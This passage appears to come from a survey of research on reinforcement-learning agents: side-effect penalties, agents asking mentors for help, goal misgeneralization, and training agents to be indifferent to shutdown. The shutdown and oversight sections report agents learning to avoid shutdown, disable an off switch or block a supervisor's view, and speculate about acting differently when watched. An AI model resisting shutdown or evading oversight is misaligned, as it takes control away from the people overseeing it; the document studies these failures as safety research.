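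A program generates the patterns. It repeatedly picks a cell that would change at the next step and alters a neighbor to make the board more stable, until nothing moves and the board is full enough. Experimenters can set how dense and complicated the patterns are, and can add features such as spawners.

Damage is harder to define here than in a level with one box, because the board changes by itself. Wainwright and Eckersley compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They run both versions of the board for another 1,000 steps and average how often each square contains each kind of cell. The side-effect score measures how much change is needed to turn one average into the other. Moving a cell by $d$ squares adds $\tanh(d/5)$ to the score, which is about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five. A cell that disappears or appears adds 1.

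As with the gridworlds, this score is only for testing. Penalizing damage to green cells directly would be easy, but real environments contain too many things that an agent might break for anyone to list them. Wainwright and Eckersley instead tried a general penalty during training, which charged a PPO agent for every cell that differed from its starting state, apart from the agent's own square and the goals. They tested the agents on 100 generated levels of each type. All scores in the table are fractions of the maximum possible:

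| Task | Penalty per cell | Task completed | Damage to green | Change to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| Create patterns | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Create patterns | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| Remove patterns | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
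| Remove patterns, with spawners | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns, with spawners | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Without a penalty, the agents became somewhat less destructive early in training, as they learned to concentrate on their task. After that, they got better at the task but no safer.

In the levels without spawners, the penalty appears to work, though the agent performs somewhat worse. With spawners, the penalty made the agent destroy the yellow patterns, because every new yellow cell counted as a departure from the starting state. (Chance alone produces a yellow score of about 0.1.) The generator's main advantage is that it let experimenters discover this by adding spawners to an otherwise similar task, whereas a static level would have made the penalty look like a partial success.

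Other baselines have problems too. If a self-driving car compares each moment with what would happen if it stopped acting, the least disruptive choice might be to stop steering. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) used SafeLife to test a different remedy, in which the agent tries to preserve its ability to earn a second, auxiliary reward.

### Asking a mentor in CoinRun

SafeLife agents cannot ask anyone about the green patterns. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for help. They trained both with PPO, placing the coin always at the end of the level for the agent and in random places for the expert. They then ran the agent in 1,000 levels where the coin had been moved. At each step, a rule decided whether the agent acted on its own or asked the expert to choose that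 action.

The first rules Trinh and colleagues tried relied on the agent's uncertainty. Under one rule, the agent asked for help if the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. Another rule used the entropy of all its action probabilities. They set the thresholds from the training levels, where the 20th percentile would by definition make the agent ask 20% of the time on those levels. They compared the rules at equal rates of asking instead of penalizing the agent for each request, since the value of a supervisor's time varies so much.

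The agent got the coin more often with each of the five uncertainty rules than it did alone, and the rules did not differ significantly from one another. But it mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. With the thresholds used, it also asked about as often as in training, so moving the coins had not made it more uncertain overall.

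The next rules triggered a request for help when an observation was unfamiliar. They used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs into as small a sphere as possible and treats an input as unfamiliar if it lands far from the center. Applied to the raw image, Deep SVDD barely improved on the uncertainty rules, perhaps because a coin covers very few pixels. It did better when applied to the activations from the agent's second-to-last layer, but it still did not trigger requests more often when the coin appeared.

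Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with the same probability at every step. This clearly beat the uncertainty rules and roughly matched the anomaly detectors. They suspect asking at random works because it brings in the expert early, before the agent has passed the coin. So most of the benefit in this experiment seems to come from the expert's skill, and very little from the agent knowing when it needs help.

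To find out how much better a rule could be, the researchers used reinforcement learning in the test levels to train two policies that decide when to ask for help. These policies are oracles, because a real agent would not have access to the test levels beforehand. Both did far better than every other rule, and better than the expert playing alone. The policy that received the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the first agent's internal activations, asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges, where coins often lay.

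### Why a confident agent may never ask

An uncertainty rule measures how unsure the agent is about its next move, given whatever it has learned to pursue. An agent that has learned to go right has no reason to hesitate at a coin on a platform. It becomes unsure at the wall, where going right stops working. Some agents might get through a whole episode without being unsure, such as a mouse that confidently heads for the dish in the dish maze.

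Detecting unfamiliar situations could help only if the detector notices the relevant difference. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal activations don't represent the coin at all. They inferred this from when the oracle asked for help and did not train a probe to look for the coin. Their conclusion may be too strong, because Hilton and colleagues found coin features in another CoinRun network. The second-to-last layer may have lost the information, or may hold it in a form that the oracle didn't learn to use.

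If a generator can produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, regret-based training can correct the agent's goal directly. Asking for help is more useful when nobody knows what those levels would look like, but that is also when the agent is least likely to recognize them.

### When to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for deciding when to ask for help. It has 19 environments: 3 from MiniGrid, 11 from Procgen and 5 in which a simulated robot arm handles objects. A novice that has mastered the training tasks faces unfamiliar ones with an expert available. At every step, a coordination policy decides which of them acts, so the novice can give up control and later take it back.

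Here, help has a price. If the expert averages a return of $\bar{G}$ over episodes of average length $\bar{L}$, each step on which it acts costs

$$\alpha \, \frac{\bar{G}}{\bar{L}}$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so each step of help costs 0.05. A novice that hands over the whole episode ends up with 5 points. One that asks for 20 steps of help and still earns the full 10 ends up with 9. At $\alpha = 1$, handing over everything earns nothing. Because users will value an expert's time differently, the benchmark combines the results for several values of $\alpha$ into one score.

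The coordination policy has to be ready before the novice works with the expert or attempts the new tasks, so it is hard to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues solve this by simulating the situation on the training tasks. A deliberately undertrained novice stands in for the novice, the real novice stands in for the expert, and they pick the threshold that works best in this simulation. The method requires some idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they could not imitate that performance closely enough.

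They compared 23 methods, including five measures of confidence, versions of Deep SVDD and asking for help at random. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. The confidence measures did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

As in the CoinRun study, the benchmark's oracle is a coordination policy trained with the real expert in the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues used it to investigate why the other methods fell short. Choosing thresholds with perfect knowledge of test performance made little difference in most environments, though CoinRun was an exception. Replacing the threshold rules with the oracle's learned policy helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. A single threshold on a single score is apparently too crude a rule for identifying when help is worthwhile.

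The methods came close to the oracle in three environments. One was LavaGap, where the novice must get past lava and its confidence drops near the edge, where a mistake would be fatal. The novice lacks a skill there, as it does in most of the other environments. In the benchmark's version of CoinRun, the new levels are harder, but the experimenters don't deliberately move the coin. The benchmark's results therefore show how well uncertainty reveals a missing skill, but provide little evidence about whether it reveals a wrong goal.

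### Agents that don't mind when they stop

An agent that never asks for help could still be safe if people can turn it off. Rainbow's indifference to interruption is one way to make this possible, but Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the method doesn't work with policy gradient algorithms such as A2C and PPO. They add that it ensures only that training never rewards the agent for avoiding shutdown, so the agent might still generalize wrongly and resist shutdown later.

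One proposal is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. In this proposal, an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it, and has no preference if it chooses at random. The agent should therefore pick randomly between a short run and a long one, then do as well as it can in the time available.

In their main gridworld, an episode lasts 4 steps unless the agent steps on a button that adds 4 more. Coins worth 1, 2 and 3 points lie around the grid, and the agent can reach the most valuable one only in the longer episode. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. To prevent this, Thornley and colleagues have the agent play the same level many times in a row and multiply its reward for a coin of value $c$ by a factor that depends on its earlier choices:

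$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here $i$ is the number of the current episode in the series, $N$ is how many times the agent has already chosen this episode length, $k$ is the number of lengths available and $m$ is the most it could collect in an episode of this length. They set $\lambda$ to 0.9. If the agent has chosen the long episode four times out of four, a fifth long episode multiplies its reward by $0.9^{2} = 0.81$, while a short one multiplies it by $0.9^{-2}$, or about 1.23. The agent can't remember earlier episodes, so it can't alternate between the two lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that every optimal policy chooses each length half the time.

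Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 for an even split between two lengths and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Ten agents trained with the new reward averaged 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Ordinary agents averaged 0.20 and 0.94. A neutrality of 0.20 corresponds to pressing the button about 97% of the time. The scheme also tolerates errors in $m$. In a test without the $m$ correction, neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one length offered ten times as much as the other.

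These agents used a table with a separate entry for each situation, so they could not generalize to new levels. Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on unseen ones:

| Algorithm | Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| PPO | New | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.00 | 0.64 |
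| A2C | New | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The ordinary agents did better on the training levels but worse on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues think choosing at random may have prevented overfitting.

Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent should press the shutdown-delay button half the time, because one that always avoided it would prefer to stop early and might misbehave to get itself turned off. They also argue that choosing at random in training would not lead the agent to resist shutdown at random in use. Outside the grid, resisting shutdown only changes the odds of stopping early and usually requires giving something up. An agent that chooses at random between stopping early and stopping later has no reason to make that sacrifice.

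The gridworlds don't test this last step, because the agent there never has to accept a lower score to change its odds of stopping early or late. Cullen and colleagues tested it with four language models, which they fine-tuned on written choices about when to shut down. In one test question, a model can increase its chance of stopping late by accepting a lower score for both stopping early and stopping late. This trade raises its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral agent would refuse it. As predicted, models trained with the new reward for random choice accepted such trades less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning. The rate fell from 87% to 68% in Qwen3-14B, and from 98% to 93% in Gemma 4 12B. All four models still accepted the trade in at least about two thirds of their answers.

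### An overseer with the right goal

The expert in the CoinRun study has the intended goal because it trained in levels with moved coins. The oracles' better scores imply that it sometimes fails to reach the coin, but it never directs the agent toward a different goal. A human supervisor might share the agent's mistake. If the supervisor also believed that the goal was to reach the end of the level, asking for help more often would not correct the mistake. Experimenters could start by varying the expert's competence, which the benchmark by Danesh and colleagues allows. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated experts may lack the biases of real people and that a fixed penalty per query is unrealistic.

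None of these reinforcement learning experiments needs an agent that thinks about its overseer. The supervisor in the gridworld is a feature of the level, like lava, that changes the reward for stepping on a tile. In the shutdown experiments, a timer, not an overseer, ends the episode. In the CoinRun study, a rule outside the agent triggers each request for help, so the agent can't choose not to ask. If asking were an ordinary action, an agent with the goal of going right might learn not to ask, because the expert would keep taking it back to the coin.

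A2C learned from many interruptions to disable the off switch. A more capable agent that understood the switch's purpose might disable it before the first interruption, or leave it alone while someone was watching. Leike and colleagues mention a toy problem by Armstrong that comes closer to testing this, in which the supervisor sees only part of the grid and the agent can block the view. Even there, an agent could learn by trial and error that blocking the view increases its reward, without any idea that someone is watching.

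## Open-ended environments

In most of the environments discussed so far, the generator changes the layout of a level but keeps the rules, the reward and any other characters the same. An open-ended environment varies these too. An agent can then learn new kinds of proxy, such as "do what the other player does", which an experimenter can't expose by changing only the layout.

### How XLand samples and selects tasks

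An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of other players (Stooke, Mahajan et al., 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The world is the terrain and the starting positions of everything in it. The game gives each player a goal. The other players are policies, ranging from one that never moves to previously trained agents.

Goals combine simple relations that a program can check in the simulator, such as whether a player is near, sees or holds an object. One goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the player earns 1 point for each step on which its goal is satisfied. There are about 200 relations, and a goal can have up to three alternatives of three relations each, which allows more than $10^{18}$ different goals.

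Unlike the CoinRun agent, an XLand agent receives its goal as an input, but it could still learn the wrong meaning for that input. If the top floor held all the yellow spheres and no other spheres during training, an agent told to hold a yellow sphere could learn to pick up any sphere on the top floor.

Most randomly sampled tasks are too easy or too hard to teach an agent much. Stooke and colleagues therefore ran the agent and a randomly acting policy ten times each on every proposed task. They trained on the task only if it met three conditions:

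1. The agent rarely gets a high score already.
2. The agent usually does better than the random policy.
3. The random policy does badly.

The second condition has the same weakness as the learnability score. It would reject levels where a mouse runs to an empty corner, because the mouse does no better there than a random policy. Stooke and colleagues were trying to produce capable agents and did not test for this.

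### Rules the agent has to discover

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended XLand in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) so that the generator also varies the rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. The generator can hide all or part of a rule from the agent. The agent, AdA, attempts each training task up to six times in a row. It keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts, so it can experiment first and use what it learned later.

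The team combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games into a pool of 25 billion tasks. It selected training tasks with a version of prioritized level replay that scored each task by estimated regret on the last attempt. This worked better than a filter like XLand's, and both worked much better than sampling tasks uniformly. AdA improved with repeated attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved about as quickly as human players.

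This ability to experiment makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from its behavior. In one test task, combining the wrong pair of objects removes both, which can make the task impossible to finish. An observer who saw only AdA's first attempt might conclude that its goal was to combine those objects, when it was testing what they do. Later attempts are better evidence of its goal.

### Following a partner who is wrong

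Shah and colleagues varied the other player when they replaced an expert bot with one that visited spheres in the wrong order. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the project that produced the agent they tested. The project's environment, GoalCycle3D, generates the terrain, the obstacles, the positions of the spheres and the order in which to visit them. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. Five spheres can form 24 cycles, and two of these earn reward (the correct cycle and its reverse), so a random guess is right one time in 12.

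During training, an expert bot shows the correct order for part of the episode and disappears at unpredictable times. The agent gets no reward for following the bot, but it is also trained to predict where the bot is. Agents trained without the prediction objective scored zero.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measure how much an agent gains from the expert with

$$\text{CT} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\text{half}} - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}$$

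where $E$ is the expert's score and the three values of $A$ are the agent's scores when the expert is present for the whole episode, the first half or not at all. An agent that can only follow matches the expert while it is there and earns nothing otherwise, so it gets $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.75$. An agent that also remembers the route gets about 1.

In a small world with four spheres and no obstacles, this measure rose to 0.75 and then toward 1 during training. It fell back toward 0 because the agent had learned to find the order by trial and error and no longer needed the expert. For more complex worlds, the training program gradually widened the range of tasks while keeping the measure high, which may have kept the agent relying on the expert.

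Shah and colleagues tested the agent in worlds with five spheres, using 100 random seeds for each kind of partner, and the partner stayed for the whole episode. They describe the resulting failure as found "in the wild", since nobody had built the agent to misgeneralize. But its designers did want it to copy. The project's original preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), reports much the same behavior as evidence of successful imitation. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown. When a bot demonstrated a wrong route and then left, the agent kept repeating that route. This is goal misgeneralization if the intended goal was to visit the right spheres, which is what the agent was rewarded for, but it looks more like success if the goal was to imitate.

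It is also unclear whether the agent was capable of the intended goal, which Shah and colleagues' definition requires. According to the preprint, the agent couldn't solve the task without a bot, so it may not have known how to find the right order alone. However, it could have avoided the penalties just by staying away from the spheres.

The expert was always right in training, so the agent was never penalized for following it. As a remedy, the preprint proposes training with a wider range of partners. This amounts to adding distinguishing levels that vary the partner's behavior rather than the map.

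### Inferring what a person wants to build

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created such a game in a simplified Minecraft, where the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan. The building area measures 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and there are more than $10^{400}$ possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier studies. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

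They first trained assistants to work with a program that imitates human builders, then tested them on 1,000 episodes with unseen houses:

| Assistant | House completed (%) | Builder's actions | Share of house built by assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |

Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses are wrong, so an assistant trained with PPO mainly learns not to build. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. Its network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the builder will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible actions. If a block has an 80% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.6 points on average. If the chance is 40%, placing it loses 0.2 points on average, so it is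 better to wait for more evidence.

Sixteen study participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate human assistants. When a participant removed one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other misplaced ones.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks slightly improved PPO. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant could earn more by preventing the person from building. The shared reward removes that incentive, but the assistant still depends on an accurate model of how people act. Assistants trained with simulated builders that simply maximized reward did worst when paired with other simulated builders.

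The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so these results provide little evidence about goal misgeneralization. An assistant that has only helped to build houses might put a roof on a courtyard. Testing this would require plans that look like a house at first and then turn into something else.

### What a score can hide

Few laboratories can train agents on the scale of XLand, but two open-source environments make similar research cheaper. XLand-MiniGrid puts XLand's changing goals and rules into a gridworld, and Craftax is a faster, extended version of Crafter, the two-dimensional Minecraft-like game that Naderi and colleagues used. Both can run on the same graphics processor as the agent, which makes training much faster.

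Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built ForageWorld on Craftax for *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. An agent has to survive in a generated arena of 96 by 96 squares but sees only 9 by 11 at a time. It needs food, water and sleep, and must avoid predators. Food comes in patches that run out and slowly refill, so the agent has to leave and return later. Each step earns 0.5 points, minus 0.2 for each of health, food, drink and energy that is below half.

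The agents' scores showed that they had learned to survive, but not how. Their paths showed that they first explored in loops around the starting point, then traveled directly between food patches they had found. According to a statistical model of their choices, they preferred patches where they had seen more food and fewer predators, and patches they had visited recently. Agents that could see only ahead explored differently from agents that could see all around, but the difference did not show in their final performance.

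The experimenters could also use an agent's internal state to predict its position 50 to 100 steps into the future better than chance. In a later account of the work, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning. The evidence is weaker than in Sokoban, where Bush and colleagues altered a plan inside the network and the agent followed the altered version. An agent's future position may be predictable simply because it habitually walks in loops.

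An additional training objective helped the agents keep track of where they were by requiring them to predict their position relative to the start. When the experimenters removed this objective, the agents could no longer predict their position better than chance, and they did worse in large arenas. The reward for survival was therefore not enough to produce an internal map of their position.

ForageWorld did not include a test that separates an intended goal from a proxy. Such a test would be harder to design in ForageWorld than in CoinRun, because a foraging agent might return to a patch for its food, its safety or its familiarity, and these often occur together.

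### The cost of a richer environment

A program can calculate the best possible return in a small maze, and so an agent's exact regret, but nobody can do this for XLand. Stooke and colleagues instead compared each agent with the best combination of agents they had trained. Their final agent's median score was 112% of this reference, which would be impossible if the reference were the true optimum. If the reference agents all pursue the same proxy, another agent that pursues it will seem to have no regret.

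The AdA team used a copy of AdA with extra training on the test tasks as its reference. The extra training made the copy a better reference by giving it a chance to correct its mistakes, but it may still have missed solutions that AdA was unlikely to try. For example, humans could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

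In the Minecraft game, anyone who knows the plan can calculate the minimum number of block changes needed to finish the house. But the assistant doesn't know the plan, so judging it against that minimum would count reasonable uncertainty as a mistake. The best possible result for an assistant that has to guess the plan is much harder to calculate.

A large set of goals also makes it difficult to infer which one an agent has learned. The method that Langosco and colleagues used in their gridworld would be infeasible with $10^{18}$ candidates. Those candidates also include only goals that XLand's designers can express as relations between objects at a single moment. "Copy the other player" is not such a relation, so it might not be among them.

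AdA trained for 100 billion steps, 500 times as many as Langosco and colleagues' agents. That would take about 23 days at the speed Stooke and colleagues report for an XLand agent running on eight specialized chips. The AdA team used only one random seed per design to compare designs, because performance had varied little between seeds. But agents with similar scores can have different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found one kind of preference in only one of 512 agents, and nobody is likely to train 512 copies of AdA to look for a similarly rare one.

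### Worlds without a program behind them

A neural network can also generate the world. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a person or an agent can move through. It generates each frame from the earlier frames and the latest action. DeepMind's SIMA 2 agent, announced that November, follows written instructions and has practiced in Genie worlds, where a Gemini model proposed tasks and estimated the reward.

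A learned world model such as Genie 3 offers far more variety than any handwritten generator, but it doesn't provide an exact reward. XLand's simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether a player is near a purple sphere. Genie 3 generates images without such a record, so a person or another model has to judge whether the agent has reached the sphere. That judge can make the same kinds of mistakes as any learned reward. If the agent then does the wrong thing, experimenters may not be able to tell whether it misgeneralized or was rewarded for the wrong behavior.

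Researchers using a world generator would also find it hard to control which goals coincide in training. If they asked for levels with the coin at the right-hand end, some levels might still have it elsewhere. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, so a few errors by the generator could change the result of an experiment.

Learned worlds may be more useful for testing than for training. Researchers could train an agent in an ordinary simulator, where the reward is exact, and then place it in generated scenes that nobody would have thought to program. People could review a few hundred of those runs, which would be impractical for the billions of steps used in training.

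## Language agents in generated tasks

A language agent can act in a gridworld without any training there. It gets its goal from the prompt and has already learned something about mazes, keys and doors in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, started with no knowledge and learned what to pursue from reward alone. If a language agent pursues something other than the stated goal, the cause may lie in its pretraining text, which the experimenters did not design.

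Arghal and colleagues tested this directly by putting GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that OpenAI released in 2025, into mazes built with MiniGrid.

### Turning a grid into text

The model received each maze as rows of symbols, with `#` for a wall, `_` for open floor, `G` for the goal and `A` for the agent. Language models read text as tokens, which can be single letters, whole words or runs of punctuation. According to *Stuck in the Matrix* (2025), one token can cover as many as 32 dots in a row. When one token covers a stretch of floor, the model needs the token's length to determine which squares lie above one another. Arghal and colleagues therefore put spaces between the symbols so that each square was one token, and numbered the rows and columns.

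This makes the input precise, but not necessarily easy to use. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, models located an X more accurately when the grid had no spaces, perhaps because the X stood out between long tokens. *GROKE* (2026) had a language model follow written directions on street maps and scored how closely its route matched the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.643 with a structured list of places, 0.633 with a plain description and 0.169 with a grid of characters. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) also presents mazes as lists of which squares connect. An agent that wanders in one format might go straight to the goal in another, so if a test uses only one format, an agent that has trouble reading the input can appear to have the wrong goal.

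The agent could see the whole maze, so a program could compute the shortest path from any square, and the agent didn't need to explore or remember. Arghal and colleagues had also tried hiding squares until the agent came within three squares of them with no wall in between. With squares hidden, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. So many capability failures would have made it hard to tell what either agent was pursuing.

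### Mazes of different sizes

Each maze was 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side and had one of six wall densities, ranging from an open room to a maze without loops. Arghal and colleagues generated ten mazes for each of the 30 combinations of size and density and ran the agent ten times in each maze. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. A run ended when the agent reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path required.

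On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the agent's moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest path from its current square. The share fell to 78.7% on the largest grids. It was 100% in open rooms and 66.6% in mazes without loops. The model ran at its "low" reasoning setting because it often failed to finish reasoning about large, dense mazes even with 10,000 tokens, so these figures don't show the best a language model could do.

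The experimenters then reflected each maze, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes alters the length of the shortest path, and none significantly affected the agent's performance. A mouse that always heads for the top-right corner would do well in a maze with the goal there and badly in its mirror image.

But if a generator places goals at random, this test could miss such a bias. Reflection would move some goals into the favored corner and others out of it, so the gains and losses would cancel out on average. The high share of optimal moves is better evidence that the agent was heading for the square marked `G`.

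### A key without a door

In another set of grids, the agent picked up a key automatically by stepping on it. The key opened a door in one grid and had no use in the others:

| Grid | Reached the goal (%) | Optimal moves (%) | Took the key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door on the way to the goal | 100.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Key but no door | 98.9 | 97.2 | 17.0 |
| Two equally short routes, key on one | 71.4 | 76.0 | 67.3 |
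| The same two routes without a key | 75.5 | 74.3 | – |

When there was no door, the agent still took the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. The key's effect was weak, however. Fewer than 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and some of those would have brought the agent closer to the key by chance.

When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the agent could pick it up without lengthening its path, and it did so about two thirds of the time. An agent with no preference would do so about half the time, but this agent might have favored that route even without the key. The fairest baseline is therefore how often it chose the same route with the key removed. Arghal and colleagues say the key lowered the success rate, but the difference is only about four runs in 100, which could easily be due to chance.

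This resembles Keys and Chests, except that the training levels there made every key worth collecting. GPT-OSS-20B had no training in these grids, and picking up the key gained it nothing. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach the goal did not fully suppress that association.

The prompt may also be responsible. The published prompt for these grids contains an explanation of how keys and doors work, an example with both, and a note labeled "Important" that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. In a grid without a door, that note could make the key seem worth fetching. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by removing this passage or by giving the key a meaningless symbol and name.

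*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and uses mazes written entirely in special tokens, so the model never sees English and can't use knowledge from pretraining. If a model trained this way pursued a useless key, its training mazes would be the likely cause.

The doorless grid is also a weaker example of a wrong goal than Keys and Chests, since the agent reached the goal in nearly every run. It doesn't fit the usual definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training reward. The intended goal comes from an instruction, and nobody knows exactly how the model's earlier training rewarded it for following instructions like this one. But testing another explanation requires only a new prompt rather than a new training run.

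### Maps and plans before and after reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it gives a move. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations just before and just after this reasoning, then trained probes to predict several things from them:

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square contains (accuracy) | 75% | 60% |
| Distance to the goal (average error, in steps) | 3.16 | 2.67 |
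| The next move (accuracy) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

The map was imprecise before the agent reasoned. Depending on grid size, the probe identified the goal's square 83–99% of the time and the agent's 72–100% of the time, but it often gave neighboring squares the same label. When it had to choose one square for each, it was off by less than two steps on average, even in the largest grids. It identified walls less accurately.

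These results come from a probe with a hidden layer, which can do some computation of its own. In 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe.

The activations after reasoning contained less information about the maze and more about the next move. The activations from before reasoning better predicted sequences of five moves or more, though the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing each move at random would succeed 0.1% of the time, but this is a weak baseline because paths often run straight, so a probe could beat it by repeating one direction.

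Arghal and colleagues also checked the agent's mistakes against the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of its non-optimal moves would have been optimal if the maze had matched the decoded map. They conclude that many mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than from not pursuing the goal. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Two of the four directions often lead closer to a goal, so a wrong move will sometimes be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The true maze also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded one did (about 87% versus 82.5%).

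It is also unclear whether the model uses this information where the probes found it. The experimenters replaced activations with those from a maze where the agent or the goal had moved. Replacing them in one layer at a time never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all layers always did. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, Bush and colleagues could redirect the agent by altering its plan in a single layer.

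### Game suites and current scores

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) combines six existing game environments into a test for language agents. The games range from simple errands in BabyAI to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master, and all of them generate their levels procedurally. Programs translate what the agent would see into text. In BabyAI, for example, the agent might read "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward" (Epoch AI, *BALROG*). In NetHack, the agent also gets a map made of text characters.

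Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in 2024, averaged 32.6% across the games. GPT-4o scored 78% in BabyAI and 33% in Crafter, according to The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board*. In NetHack, no model averaged more than 1.6%.

Some of the failures would mislead anyone trying to infer a model's goal. Models often left the NetHack dungeon soon after the start, which ends the game, although they correctly described this consequence when asked in a separate conversation. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". A language agent's answers about a game are therefore poor evidence of how it will play. Gemini models scored zero in TextWorld, a text adventure, because Google's system had flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe.

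NetHack's own points don't track progress toward winning very well, so Paglieri and colleagues devised a score that converts the deepest dungeon level and highest experience level an agent reaches into the probability that a human player at that point goes on to win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents to play NetHack, uses this score as its main measure of progress. The score is still a proxy, because an agent that rushes downstairs gets credit for depth even if it is much less prepared to survive there than the human players whose games set the scale.

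Scores have risen a great deal since then. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report that GPT-6 Astra reached 20.6% in the best of five NetHack games on the BALROG leaderboard. They gave another model, GPT-5.6, coding tools and a searchable log of everything that had happened. Its highest score in the first game of a five-game series was 25.7%, and its highest in any game was 40.8%. The best game in a series averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. But all five games in a series used the same seed, so the agent may have benefited from remembering the dungeon, much as early Atari agents memorized their levels.

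Models have improved even more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games whose rules and goals the player must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The score rose to 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In this second setup, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

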